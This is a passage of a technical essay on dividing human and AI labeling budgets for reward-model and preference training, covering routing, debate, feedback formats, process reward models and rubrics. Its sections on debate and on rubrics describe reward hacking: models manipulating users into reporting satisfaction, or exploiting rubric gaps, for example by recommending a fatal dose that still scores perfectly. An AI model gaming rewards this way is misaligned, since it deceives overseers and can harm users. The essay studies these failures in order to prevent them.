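With 100 cases of each kind and a budget of $200, a developer who sends people the cases with the lowest AI confidence will spend the money on labeling all the polite replies and factual questions. That adds about 25 correct labels. Spending the $200 on the legal answers adds 55, but the AI judge is confidently wrong about those, so they would be among the last cases sent to people. Paying people to check the arithmetic would make the labels slightly worse.

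In practice, a developer can see how confident an AI judge is but not how often it is right. Researchers have tried to estimate the judge's accuracy by comparing it with other models, looking for labels that don't fit the rest of the data, and learning from mistakes that people have already corrected.

### Estimating the AI judge's mistakes

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, compared the AI judge with other models. Their judge was a small Qwen model that read a person's profile and predicted which of two responses that person would prefer. Three other models made the same predictions. If the judge gives response A a chance of $p$ and the other models give it an average chance of $\mu$, the judge's expected squared error is

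$$s = \mu(1-p)^2 + (1-\mu)p^2 = (p-\mu)^2 + \mu(1-\mu)$$

When the judge gives a probability of 95% and the other models give 20%, $s$ is 0.72. When they all give 95%, it is 0.05, and when they all give 50%, it is 0.25. Routing by the judge's uncertainty alone would put the 50% case first and rank the other two equally.

A score of 0.25 for an even split makes sense here because the goal is to learn one particular person's preference, and a single answer from that person settles it. A developer who wants to know what people in general prefer would learn much less from one person's answer to an evenly split question.

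Like Miranda and colleagues in 2025, Ding and colleagues kept the AI labels for every comparison that people didn't label. They also gave priority to a designated group and to people whose preferences the judge predicted badly. If the judge's average squared error was 0.3 for one person and 0.1 for another, an equally informative label counted about 2.5 times as much for the first. With human labels on 20% of comparisons, the trained model closed 75% to 86% of the gap in preference prediction between training on AI labels alone and training on correct labels alone.

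The "human" labels were synthetic preferences from an existing dataset, so the experiment didn't include real people's mistakes and changes of mind. Some of the three other models are much larger than the four-billion-parameter judge. A developer with access to them could use them as judges directly, which might leave fewer mistakes for people to correct.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to find AI labels that don't fit the rest. GPT-4o labels every comparison, and the reward model trains on those labels. For each pair, the method calculates a margin by subtracting the reward of the response GPT-4o rejected from the reward of the one it chose. A large positive margin means the label fits the general pattern, and a margin near or below zero means it doesn't. The method keeps the labels with large margins, automatically reverses those with the most negative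 margins, and sends people the pairs with the next-lowest margins. It then trains a new reward model, counting each human label four times and leaving out many of the doubtful AI labels, and repeats.

On HH-RLHF, the method used human labels for 6% of the data, or about 9,700 pairs, and raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of forum posts, it used 7% and raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. Xu and colleagues also trained language models with DPO and had an AI judge compare their responses with those of the SFT model. These are the win rates:

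| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

For the same number of human labels, targeting improved the reward model's accuracy 15.9 times as much as random choice on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. Much of this advantage seems to come from what happens after people supply the labels, when the method gives them extra weight and removes doubtful AI labels. In a version that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, accuracy on HH-RLHF reached 87.7% after five rounds. Without those two steps, it reached only 75.8%, almost the same as with no human labels (75.7%). A few thousand corrections have little effect if the training data still contains many more wrong labels of the same kind.

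The accuracy figures also depend on an unusual definition of a human label. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label it disagreed with, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. Each "human" label then matched that model's preference, which made the labels easier for another reward model to learn. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers who labeled HH-RLHF only about 63% of the time on average, so a developer shouldn't expect to match new human judgments 90% of the time. The 6% figure also doesn't count the full set of human labels needed for this cleaning step.

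The third approach is to learn from past corrections. *Selective Annotation via Data Allocation* (Huang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) considers both what people should label and what the model can safely label itself. Most earlier methods sent people the cases that would teach the model most and left the model to label the rest. Huang and colleagues' method, SANT, adds a second network that predicts whether the model will get a case wrong. This network learns from cases that people have already labeled, using the model's answer and its uncertainty on similar cases. SANT multiplies the prediction by a score for how much the case would teach the model, then sends the cases with the highest results to people.

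The table shows how accurate the model was on the cases it labeled itself. For tagging, this is how often a correct tag appeared in its top ten:

| Task | Share of cases people labeled | People got random cases | People got the most uncertain cases | SANT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 20% | 82.4% | 85.1% | 85.6% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 50% | 82.2% | 93.2% | 93.8% |
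| Relations between concepts | 20% | 55.8% | 58.9% | 56.8% |
| Relations between concepts | 50% | 55.9% | 63.1% | 71.8% |
| Tags for scientific papers | 20% | 49.5% | 48.2% | 49.9% |
| Tags for scientific papers | 50% | 49.6% | 48.5% | 55.3% |

The model's uncertainty predicted its mistakes well on film reviews, the easiest task. On paper tagging, it was slightly worse than choosing at random, as we would expect if the model were often confidently wrong. Predicting mistakes directly worked better when people labeled half the cases. When they labeled 20%, this method made little difference, probably because the network had seen too few corrections. Preference datasets often have human labels for an even smaller share, so a developer may need to collect a few thousand corrections before this approach is useful.

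Most of the benefit came from having people label the cases the model was likely to get wrong. With half the cases labeled by people, a version that used only the predicted mistakes scored 71.6% on relations between concepts, almost as high as the full method. A version that used only the learning score reached 65.4%. Huang and colleagues found no significant evidence that either way of choosing cases made the model itself better on new data. Their simulated experts always gave the correct answer with the same effort, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the hardest cases also take people longest.

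### How Skywork combined human and AI labels

In the methods above, a human label mostly replaces one AI label. Skywork's annotators also guided the AI judges. Liu and colleagues started with 40 million existing preference pairs from public datasets and used human labels on a small fraction of them to decide which of the others to trust. The process had two stages, and the first ran for eight rounds:

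1. AI models describe each pair, including its subject, how objective and how controversial the choice is, and what a good response should do.
2. People check some of the pairs, correct the descriptions and choose the better response. Liu and colleagues call these pairs *gold*.
3. A reward model trains on pairs that AI judges have labeled, called *silver*, and the researchers test it on the gold pairs.
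4. For each gold pair that the reward model gets wrong, the system retrieves the eight most similar unchecked pairs. It retrieves fewer when the reward model is right, such as four if the model gave the correct choice a 60% chance and one if it gave 90%.
5. AI judges label the retrieved pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. The new labels join the silver set, people add more gold labels, and the next round begins.

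People do no labeling in the second stage. The researchers train another reward model on the gold pairs alone. The system keeps an existing label if that label agrees with this gold model and with either the AI judges or the best reward model from the first stage. The final dataset contains 26 million pairs, at least 52 for each of the fewer than 500,000 pairs that people had fully checked.

An experiment with an earlier collection of 16 million pairs showed how much the filtering mattered. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not raise the reward model's score above its starting point. With filtered data, the score kept rising, and it rose most in the second stage, when the most data was added. These are the average benchmark scores from the first stage:

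| Training data | At the start | After eight rounds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original labels, no filtering | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, rejected labels reversed and added back | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Reversing the rejected labels helped only when people had guided the filtering. Without that guidance, it left the final score almost unchanged, at 74.5. In a single-round test, filtering by AI alone raised the score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Adding similar human-labeled pairs to the AI judges' prompts gave a score 0.9 points higher than AI filtering without those examples.

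The results suggest that a developer should use some human labels to teach and test the AI judge, as well as to correct individual cases. But the full process changes several things at once, and Liu and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat all eight rounds with each part removed in turn. So we don't know how much of the final improvement came from the choice of cases for AI labeling, the examples in the prompts or the gold reward model.

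Skywork's data is also a rough guide to which judgments can be left to AI. Without human guidance, AI judges matched the gold labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones, 6 and 13 points below people working without AI tools. With human guidance and similar examples in the prompt, they matched 93% and 84%. The people who made the gold labels had used AI tools, which may make the AI-assisted methods look better than they are.

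Liu and colleagues give an example budget of $50,000, with human labels at 50 cents each, guided AI labels at five cents and pairs in the automatic stage at one cent. They suggest spending $25,000 on 50,000 human labels and the rest on 500,000 AI labels and several million automatically filtered pairs. But 500,000 AI labels would use up the remaining $25,000, leaving nothing for the filtered pairs. The budget would cover 50,000 human labels, 300,000 AI labels and one million filtered pairs.

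### When AI helps the person judge

The developer can also try to make each human judgment faster or more accurate. An AI model can check facts, run code or point out possible mistakes, leaving the final decision to a person.

Skywork tested this by having the same annotators filter three sets of response pairs with different amounts of help. When they saw only the conversation and two responses, their filtering raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. When they also saw the AI-written descriptions of each pair, the score rose by 1.1 points. With search engines and AI models to check facts and code, it rose by 3.2 points.

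The improvement from the tools is fairly convincing, but the improvement from the descriptions is less certain because reward models trained on the three sets before this experiment differed by up to 0.6 points, almost as much as the 0.7-point difference between the first two results.

Liu and colleagues also had AI models check objective responses in batches before annotators saw them. They report that this drastically improved efficiency, but not how many minutes it saved. The comparison measured only the reward model's score, so it can't show how often annotators accepted a wrong AI answer.

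That matters because assistance can do the most harm on the cases that routing sends to people. Suppose an unaided person takes five minutes and is right 80% of the time. With an AI suggestion, the person takes two minutes, catches half of the AI's mistakes and wrongly rejects 2% of its correct answers. If the AI is right with probability $a$, the assisted person is right with probability

$$0.98a + 0.5(1-a)$$

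On ordinary cases where the AI is right 90% of the time, the assisted person is right 93% of the time, so assistance saves time and improves accuracy. But if the routing rule selects cases where the AI is right only 40% of the time, the assisted person is right 69% of the time, 11 points worse than without help. Assistance improves accuracy only when the AI is right more than about 62% of the time.

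On these cases, most of the assisted person's mistakes repeat the AI's, so more assisted labels would teach the model the same errors. Assistance saves so much time that, by the earlier formula, $N(2p-1)^2$, an hour of assisted judgments has about the same value as an hour of unaided ones. But the formula overstates the value of the assisted judgments here, because it assumes that mistakes are independent. For cases that the AI judge probably gets wrong, I think people should record their own verdict before they see the AI's, and use tools that provide evidence, such as a search engine, rather than a recommended answer.

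A developer can measure over-reliance with the sentinel tasks described earlier. They should also time the raters, since carefully checking a bad suggestion may take longer than working without one.

### Asking a person to check only one step

Some work is too long for a person to check in full, even with good tools. In a *debate*, two AI models argue about whether an answer is correct, and a person judges the argument. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this method in 2018, but under their theory the honest model could need an impractical amount of computing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved that other versions of debate avoid this problem.

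The motivating example is a long legal contract, where a single misplaced comma can be expensive. Suppose one model, the proposer, writes a contract and a justification with 10,000 steps. A second model, the challenger, looks for a step that a careful person would reject. The person then checks only that step. The challenger wins if the step is wrong, and the proposer wins otherwise. Training rewards each model for winning, so a proposer that faces a good challenger does best by making every step correct.

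At one minute per step, a full review would take about 167 hours. Checking 100 random steps would take less than two hours but have only a 1% chance of finding a single bad step. If a challenger finds the bad step, the person can settle the matter in about a minute.

Under the theorem, the number of human judgments in a debate can stay constant however long the computation is. The honest model needs only a little more computing than solving the problem would take, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The method is called *doubly efficient* because both the honest model's work and the person's stay manageable.

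The guarantee assumes that the models can write out their reasoning in a form that people could check completely, given enough time. It also assumes that the models are good at predicting how a person would judge each step. In theory, they can consult human judgment freely while they argue, but in training they have to rely on what they have already learned about people. The basic version also assumes that a person always gives the same answer to the same question. A later version allows random variation but treats each answer as independent, so it does not correct a bias that every reviewer shares.

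The theorem limits the number of human judgments per debate, but not the total human time spent on training. Training may need many debates, and an expert may need an hour to understand the disputed step. The proof also doesn't show that training will produce a challenger good enough to find the mistakes. Obfuscated arguments, where nobody can efficiently locate the error, would be a serious problem for the challenger.

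A follow-up paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), counts everything the judge reads, including the message identifying the disputed step. For a computation of $m$ simple logical operations, the judge reads at most $\log_2(m) + 3$ bits. With about a million operations, that is 23 bits: 20 to identify the disputed operation, two for its inputs and one for its claimed output. This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who follows fixed rules. A bit in the proof is much simpler than a sentence in a contract, so the figure can't be converted into minutes of human work.

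### The mistakes that routing can't find

The main objection to routing is that the AI judge and the model in training may share a mistake. They may have learned from similar text, or even come from the same company. If both treat an invented court case as real, the model will cite it and the judge will approve the answer with high confidence. Training may then reinforce such answers.

Each of the methods above can miss this kind of mistake. In Ding and colleagues' method, if the other models also give the bad answer a 95% chance of being preferred, the estimated error is only 0.05. If just 10% of people preferred that answer, the true error would be about 0.81. In Xu and colleagues' method, a consistent mistake becomes part of the pattern the reward model learns, so the method might keep the wrong labels and reverse the few correct ones. Huang and colleagues' mistake predictor learns about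 a type of error only after people have labeled examples of it. In a debate, the challenger may also rate the false claim as true and so not object to it.

The usual reply is to have people check a random sample of the cases that the rule would otherwise leave to AI. Random selection gives every such case a chance of review, even when all the models agree. Xu and colleagues included a small check of this kind, in which people label fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, drawn from those with large margins. For HH-RLHF, that is at most 161 pairs. The table shows the chance that a random sample contains at least one example of a mistake:

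| How often the mistake occurs | 161 cases | 500 cases | 3,000 cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 case in 100 | 80% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 case in 1,000 | 15% | 39% | 95% |
| 1 case in 10,000 | 2% | 5% | 26% |

A small sample of cases reviewed by people can show that an AI judge has misunderstood the whole task, but it often won't include a rare mistake. Even if it does, one example may not be enough for the developer to recognize a pattern. The reviewers need enough time and expertise to see the mistake, and they shouldn't see the AI judge's verdict before reaching their own. If they share the false belief that led to the mistake, a larger random sample won't help.

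Skywork tested its automatic filter on random samples. People agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of those it reversed. When the researchers used two of their older reward models as the filter, the figures were 71% and 60%. The new filter was better, but people still rejected about one in seven of the labels it kept.

Random checks use human labels that could have corrected more mistakes elsewhere. Suppose a developer can afford 5,000 labels and uses 500 on a random sample of the cases the AI judge would normally handle alone. If the judge is wrong on 2% of those cases, the sample will find about 10 mistakes. If it is wrong on 40% of the cases that the rule sends to people, the same 500 labels would have found about 200 mistakes there. The developer gives up about 190 corrections to learn how often the judge is wrong on cases people don't normally check.

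I think the random sample is worth the labels it uses. The rule chose the other 4,500 cases because they looked doubtful, so their 40% error rate is a poor guide to the error rate among the rest. The sample can also show what the rule misses. If 8 of the 10 mistakes involve invented court cases, the developer can send all answers with legal citations to people, or check the citations against a database, then draw a new random sample to see whether the error rate has fallen.

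## Which form of feedback teaches most per hour of human work?

In the hour a person spends checking an AI judge's verdicts, they could instead write a few example answers, compare dozens of responses, mark the first wrong step in several solutions, or draft criteria that an AI judge will apply thousands of times. Example answers usually teach the most per hour when a model has had only pre-training. Comparisons become more useful once the model can write reasonable answers. Marking steps helps most when a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and written criteria are worth the time when they are used to score many responses.

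### How much information a judgment can carry

Information theory puts an upper limit on what a judgment can convey. One *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most 1 bit, and mistakes reduce that. If a rater picks the better response with probability $q$ and makes mistakes at random, each comparison carries at most

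$$1 - \left(q\log_2\frac{1}{q} + (1-q)\log_2\frac{1}{1-q}\right)$$

bits. The part in brackets is the uncertainty that remains because the rater might be wrong. For a rater who is right 75% of the time, it is $0.31 + 0.50 = 0.81$, which leaves 0.19 bits. A developer therefore needs at least five or six such comparisons to learn as much as one perfect comparison could convey. At 84%, the accuracy implied by the agreement between OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors, the figure is 0.37 bits.

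There are $4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 24$ ways to rank four responses, so a ranking carries at most $\log_2 24 = 4.6$ bits. This is less than six bits, even though a ranking contains six pairwise comparisons, because some comparisons follow from others. A rater who puts A above B and B above C has also put A above C. Ranking is still an efficient use of reading time, since four responses ranked together yield up to 4.6 bits, while the same four read as two separate pairs yield at most 2.

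Marking the first mistake in a ten-step solution has 11 possible outcomes, including no mistake, so it carries at most 3.5 bits. Text can carry much more. A language model reads it as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and each token from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry up to 15 bits.

To compare these forms per hour, we also need to know how long each one takes. However, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, point out that most open datasets come without any cost estimates. The times in this table are invented:

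| Form of feedback | Minutes each | Most bits each | Most bits per hour | What it can convey |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Comparison of two responses | 2 | 1 | 30 | Which one is better |
| Ranking of four responses | 5 | 4.6 | 55 | Their order, but not the size of the gaps |
| First mistake in ten steps | 4 | 3.5 | 52 | Where the reasoning goes wrong |
| Ten yes-or-no criteria | 5 | 10 | 120 | Which requirements the response meets |
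| Critique of 50 tokens | 5 | 750 | 9,000 | What is wrong and how to fix it |
| Example answer of 200 tokens | 15 | 3,000 | 12,000 | What a good response looks like |

An hour of writing example answers yields 400 times as many bits as an hour of comparisons, but this ratio overstates how much more the answers teach. Most of the tokens in an answer are ordinary wording that the model could already predict, or arbitrary choices that another good answer would make differently.

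A DeepMind experiment shows that the amount of text people supply can matter little. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school math in two ways. One version imitated full written solutions, each hundreds of tokens long. The other wrote its own solutions and trained on those that reached the right answer, so people had to supply only the answer, which was 1 to 4 tokens. The first version got 22.3% of final answers wrong, and the second got 23.5% wrong.

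The limits also ignore what the model already predicts. If a reward model correctly gives response A a 95% chance of winning, even a perfect verdict adds only 0.29 bits on average. The excess description length, discussed earlier, accounts for this by measuring how improbable the labels are under the model's predictions. But an improbable label can still be trivial, such as a preference for one spelling over another. A single bit can also be very valuable, since a yes-or-no decision about whether a model may reveal a customer's address could settle thousands of future cases.

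### Example answers first, then comparisons

Raghavendra and colleagues carried out more than 1,000 training runs to learn how to split a budget between example answers for SFT and comparisons for DPO. The budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, and the models had fewer than ten billion parameters. The tasks were summarizing forum posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving grade-school math problems.

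With fewer than 1,000 examples, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone worked best. As the budget grew, the best mixtures included a larger share of comparisons. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT worked about as well as 20,000 with three-quarters used for SFT. In math, though, even the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone.

Spending the whole budget on comparisons worked badly, especially in math. A model fresh from pre-training often answered a math problem with a single word or phrase. DPO penalizes a model for moving far from its starting point, which seems to have stopped the model from learning to write out its reasoning. Spending less than 10% of the budget on SFT before DPO improved performance by 15% to 20% on math tests such as GSM8K.

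That 10% is a share of examples, and the share of human time can be much larger. With the invented times above, 1,000 example answers take 250 hours and 9,000 comparisons take 300, so a tenth of the examples takes 45% of the time. Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the price of an example answer from a fifth of the price of a comparison to ten times that price. At most prices, comparisons were the better purchase after some initial SFT. They estimated similar prices for human work, at $0.50 to $1.00 per example answer and $0.67 per comparison. However, $1 for an answer that takes 15 minutes to write is $4 an hour, so careful example answers would probably cost far more.

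### How precise does the split need to be?

Wang and colleagues, whose estimates of labeling and computing costs appeared earlier, looked for the whole range of splits that work nearly as well as the best one. If $r$ is the share of the budget that goes to SFT and $P(r)$ is the trained model's score, a split is near-optimal when

$$P(r) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,P_{\max}$$

where $P_{\max}$ is the best score at any split and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. If the best score is 80, a 10% tolerance accepts every split that scores at least 72.

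They tested five SFT shares (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%) on the same four tasks, using Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and budgets of up to 15,000 examples. Most runs used DPO for the second stage, and some used GRPO, which gave similar but less stable results. They excluded budgets below 5,000 examples from the main analysis because scores there fluctuated too much to compare splits reliably.

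For most tasks, the near-optimal splits at a 10% tolerance covered 55% to 75% of the range from no SFT to all SFT. They generally covered more of it when example answers cost more than comparisons. A developer with a budget of this size can therefore choose a split partly for practical reasons, such as which kind of rater is available.

However, a 10% tolerance can hide a large loss. On the helpfulness task, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters scored about 2.0 before training and about 2.3 after training with a larger budget. A split that scored 2.07 would count as near-optimal at 10%, although it delivered less than a quarter of the improvement. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some ranges may be wide because training barely helps at any split. When the starting score is high, a developer should set the tolerance as a share of the improvement.

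### Finding the split with a small model

The near-optimal range also carried over from small models to larger ones more reliably than the single best split did. Wang and colleagues suggest training the smallest model in a family at all five splits, using the full planned budget, and choosing the middle of its near-optimal range. In tests on Llama and Qwen 2.5 models with one to eight billion parameters, this choice was near-optimal for the larger model 94% of the time at a 5% tolerance and 97% at 10%.

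They also compared the method with simply dividing the budget evenly. The table shows how often each choice was near-optimal for the larger models:

| Task and model family | Small-model test, 5% tolerance | Even split, 5% tolerance | Small-model test, 10% tolerance | Even split, 10% tolerance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Helpfulness, Llama | 95% | 20% | 100% | 70% |
| Instruction following, Llama | 95% | 40% | 95% | 70% |
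| Instruction following, Qwen 2.5 | 90% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The test costs about $2 in computing for five runs with 10,000 examples each, but the developer needs enough labels for every split. Testing both all-SFT and all-DPO at a budget of 10,000 takes 10,000 example answers and 10,000 comparisons, which is twice the budget the test is meant to divide. Wang and colleagues could use existing datasets, but a developer who has to pay for new labels may not have that option. That developer could run the test on machine-made labels or on data from a similar task, but would have to assume that the best split is the same for both.

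The near-optimal range generally widened as models grew. This may mean that the split matters less for large models, but Wang and colleagues warn that part of the widening comes from setting the tolerance as a percentage of the best score. Suppose that switching from the best split to another lowers the score by 6 points for both a small and a large model. If the small model's best score is 30, a 10% tolerance allows a loss of only 3 points, so the second split falls outside the range. If the large model's best score is 80, the tolerance is 8 points, so the same split falls within it, even though the large model is just as sensitive to the split.

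To check how much this mattered, they repeated the analysis with a fixed margin in points, based on the smallest model's best score. The range of near-optimal splits widened about as much as before for the Qwen models but less for Llama, and on math the Llama range narrowed as models grew. A wider range on the large model also makes overlap with the small model's range more likely. Even so, near-optimal ranges carried over better than exact best splits in three of the four settings they checked with the fixed margin. This is good evidence for using small models as a guide, but not for assuming that large models are insensitive to the split.

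These experiments trained and tested each model on the same kind of task, so a developer whose labels must improve many different abilities at once can't rely on these ranges.

### Marking steps or marking outcomes

A judge can give *outcome feedback*, on the final result only, or *process feedback*, on each step. In the DeepMind experiment, models trained on full solutions and models trained only on final answers got similar numbers of answers right. But among solutions with a correct final answer, about 11% contained a reasoning mistake when the model was trained on full solutions, compared with about 20% when it was trained only on final answers. In one faulty solution, the model wrote that there are two days in a day but still correctly calculated how many face masks a man uses in two days.

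Those error rates are uncertain because raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. The 20% figure would be 8% if both raters had to agree on a mistake and 32% if one was enough. For the 11% figure, the range is 5% to 18%.

Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models to choose the best of 96 solutions to each problem. With a model trained on full solutions, this cut the rate of hidden reasoning mistakes from 11.4% to 4.4% when the reward model had learned only from final answers, and to 3.5% when it had learned from human marks on the steps. Most of the benefit therefore didn't require step marks, which covered 1,560 solutions after about 20% of the data was discarded because of unreliable raters or ambiguous problems. The researchers caution that math may be unusual because a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. In other areas, bad behavior can improve the result,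 as when a model manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for process feedback on harder problems. People labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written for MATH competition problems. OpenAI used reward models to choose among 1,860 solutions to each test problem. The reward model trained on step labels chose a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for one trained on final answers and 69.6% for a simple vote among the solutions.

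The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with smaller models trained on identical data, which the large reward model labeled in place of people. Process feedback produced better results than outcome feedback at every amount of data they tried.

People marked each solution only up to its first mistake. Without an answer key, they would have to look for mistakes anyway to decide whether a solution is correct, so recording where the first one occurs adds little work. For a ten-step solution, this raises the most information a label can carry from 1 bit to 3.5 bits for about the same reading time. With an answer key, as in MATH, software can label outcomes with almost no human work, so the extra accuracy has to justify all the hours people spend labeling steps.

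Lightman and colleagues also chose which solutions to show people, favoring those that reached a wrong answer but that the reward model rated highly. The reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these. In the experiment with simulated labels, this made each label about 2.6 times as useful as a label on a randomly chosen solution.

### Can software mark the steps?

Step labels take so much human work that researchers soon looked for ways to make them automatically. In the best-known method, Math-Shepherd, people supply only the final answer to each problem. A model then completes the solution several times from each step, and the step gets a high score if many of the completions reach that answer.

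This measures whether a model can still reach the right answer from a given step, which isn't the same as whether the step is correct. A capable model may recover from a mistake, or fail after a correct step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested how much the difference matters by training reward models on three kinds of label:

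| Source of step labels | Training samples | Score for finding the first mistake | Accuracy when choosing among eight solutions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Repeated completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The first score is high only if the reward model both locates mistakes and recognizes solutions that have none. Human labels gave the best result with less than a third as many samples. Although these labels came only from MATH problems, their advantage was largest on harder olympiad questions.

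The order reverses in the last column because a chosen solution counts as a success whenever its final answer is right, even if the reasoning is wrong. None of the three reward models beat a majority vote among the eight solutions, which was right 66.2% of the time. A developer who tests a reward model only this way could conclude that human step labels are worthless.

AI judges have since improved. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, used QwQ-32B, a model trained for long reasoning, to label steps. They kept only the solutions on which an ensemble of reward models was uncertain, about 60% of a pool of more than a million. The resulting reward model scored 75.0 on the same test of finding mistakes, compared with the 57.5 they report for the human labels. This shows that a developer can now train a better step checker for math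 without paying people to label the training steps. It doesn't show that QwQ's labels were more accurate than people's, because the AI-labeled set was much larger and covered different problems.

Other methods reduce the computing needed. *Athena* (2025) keeps a step label only when completions from a weak model and a strong model agree on it, and reports that a small set of these labels is enough. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) labels steps without repeated completions and reports better results than completion-based labels give. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, which learns step rewards directly from final-answer labels while the language model trains.

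People still have to supply reliable tests. Zhang and colleagues needed human-marked solutions to discover that completion-based labels were poor at finding mistakes. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes human step labels as the starting material for many automatic methods. A few thousand carefully marked solutions may therefore be more useful as a test than as a small addition to a million automatic labels.

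The automatic methods are also less convincing outside math. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single action by an agent often isn't clear-cut, so researchers estimate it from the final result. Its method uses programs instead of human labels to check that each step's output has the required form. But a correctly formatted database query can still delete the wrong records. Human step marking is likely to add most per hour on agent work where the final result does little to reveal a harmful step and no program can recognize one.

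### Writing the criteria once

The criteria in a rubric can carry different weights. If $c_j$ is 1 when a response meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion, a typical reward is

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 3 points for explaining the likely cause, 2 for listing the warning signs and 1 for plain language. A response in plain language that explains the cause but leaves out the warning signs gets $4/6$, or 0.67. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that checking an answer against a key is a special case of a rubric, with a single criterion.

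A rubric saves time when it is used to grade many responses. Suppose an expert needs an hour to write and test a rubric for one prompt, and five minutes to judge a response directly. The rubric then saves time from the 13th response onward. An RL run that makes eight attempts at the prompt on each of ten passes produces 80 responses, so the expert spends 45 seconds per response. These times are invented, and a rubric for specialist work could take much longer.

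Rubrics save time but cover fewer prompts, because each new prompt needs its own rubric. In 100 hours, the expert could write rubrics for 100 prompts or directly judge one response to each of 1,200 prompts. General written rules avoid this limit. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human harmlessness labels with a model's judgments based on a list of written principles. If a team spends 40 hours writing such a list and an AI judge applies it to a million responses, each response takes about a seventh of a second of human time. But with a general rule such as "avoid giving dangerous advice", the AI judge must decide what is dangerous in each case, while a rubric for one medical question can specify the dose.

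The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) collects evidence that rubrics can improve training. In one project, combining answer keys for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than either alone. In another, rubrics penalized bad reasoning in math solutions that an answer key would have accepted, which gives some of the benefit of process feedback without marks on every solution. A third used criteria written by experts to train models with 4 to 235 billion parameters to follow complex instructions, and the models also improved on agent tasks that weren't part of the training.

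Some developers may already have suitable rubrics. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes researchers' use of expert rubrics to evaluate work such as replicating research and professional reasoning. Training on those rubrics saves expert time, but the developer then needs different criteria to test the model, since a model trained on a rubric will do well on it.

A model can also exploit a rubric, because the formula doesn't penalize faults that no criterion mentions. In the medical example, a response that explains the cause, lists the warning signs and uses plain language gets a perfect score even if it also recommends a fatal dose. RL makes high-scoring responses more common, so a gap that affects few responses at the start of training can affect many by the end. An AI judge that applies the rubric adds its own weaknesses. *VeriGate* (2026) warns of a similar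 problem with learned step scorers, where models trained directly on the scores can exploit the scorer's flaws without reasoning any better.

A developer should therefore keep some expert time for checking the highest-scoring responses as training continues. If 5% of them exploit the same gap in the criteria, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. A written critique is especially useful here because the expert's reason for rejecting a response can become a new criterion, so five minutes of writing can correct every later response with the same fault.

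## How should one budget be divided among tasks and rare cases?

Developers usually train one model for many kinds of work, so the same budget has to cover customer support, programming, medical questions and other tasks. If the aim is to measure the model's performance, most labels should go to the tasks where verdicts vary most. Training needs a different rule, because a label is useful there only if the model learns from it. Under either rule, a failure that happens once in 10,000 cases will get almost no labels unless the developer deliberately looks for it.

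### Put more labels where verdicts vary more

Statisticians measure the spread of a set of verdicts by its standard deviation, $\sigma$. If a developer averages $n$ verdicts on a task, the variance of that average (its expected squared error) is $\sigma^2/n$. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out how to divide a sample so that the total error is as small as possible. *Neyman allocation*, adjusted for cost, gives task $q$ a number of labels in proportion to

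$$\frac{W_q\,\sigma_q}{\sqrt{c_q}}$$

where $W_q$ is the task's weight in the overall score and $c_q$ is the cost of one label.

Take two equally important tasks with spreads of 0.1 and 0.4, and 100 labels at the same price. The rule gives the tasks 20 and 80 labels:

| Labels on each task | Variance, first task | Variance, second task | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
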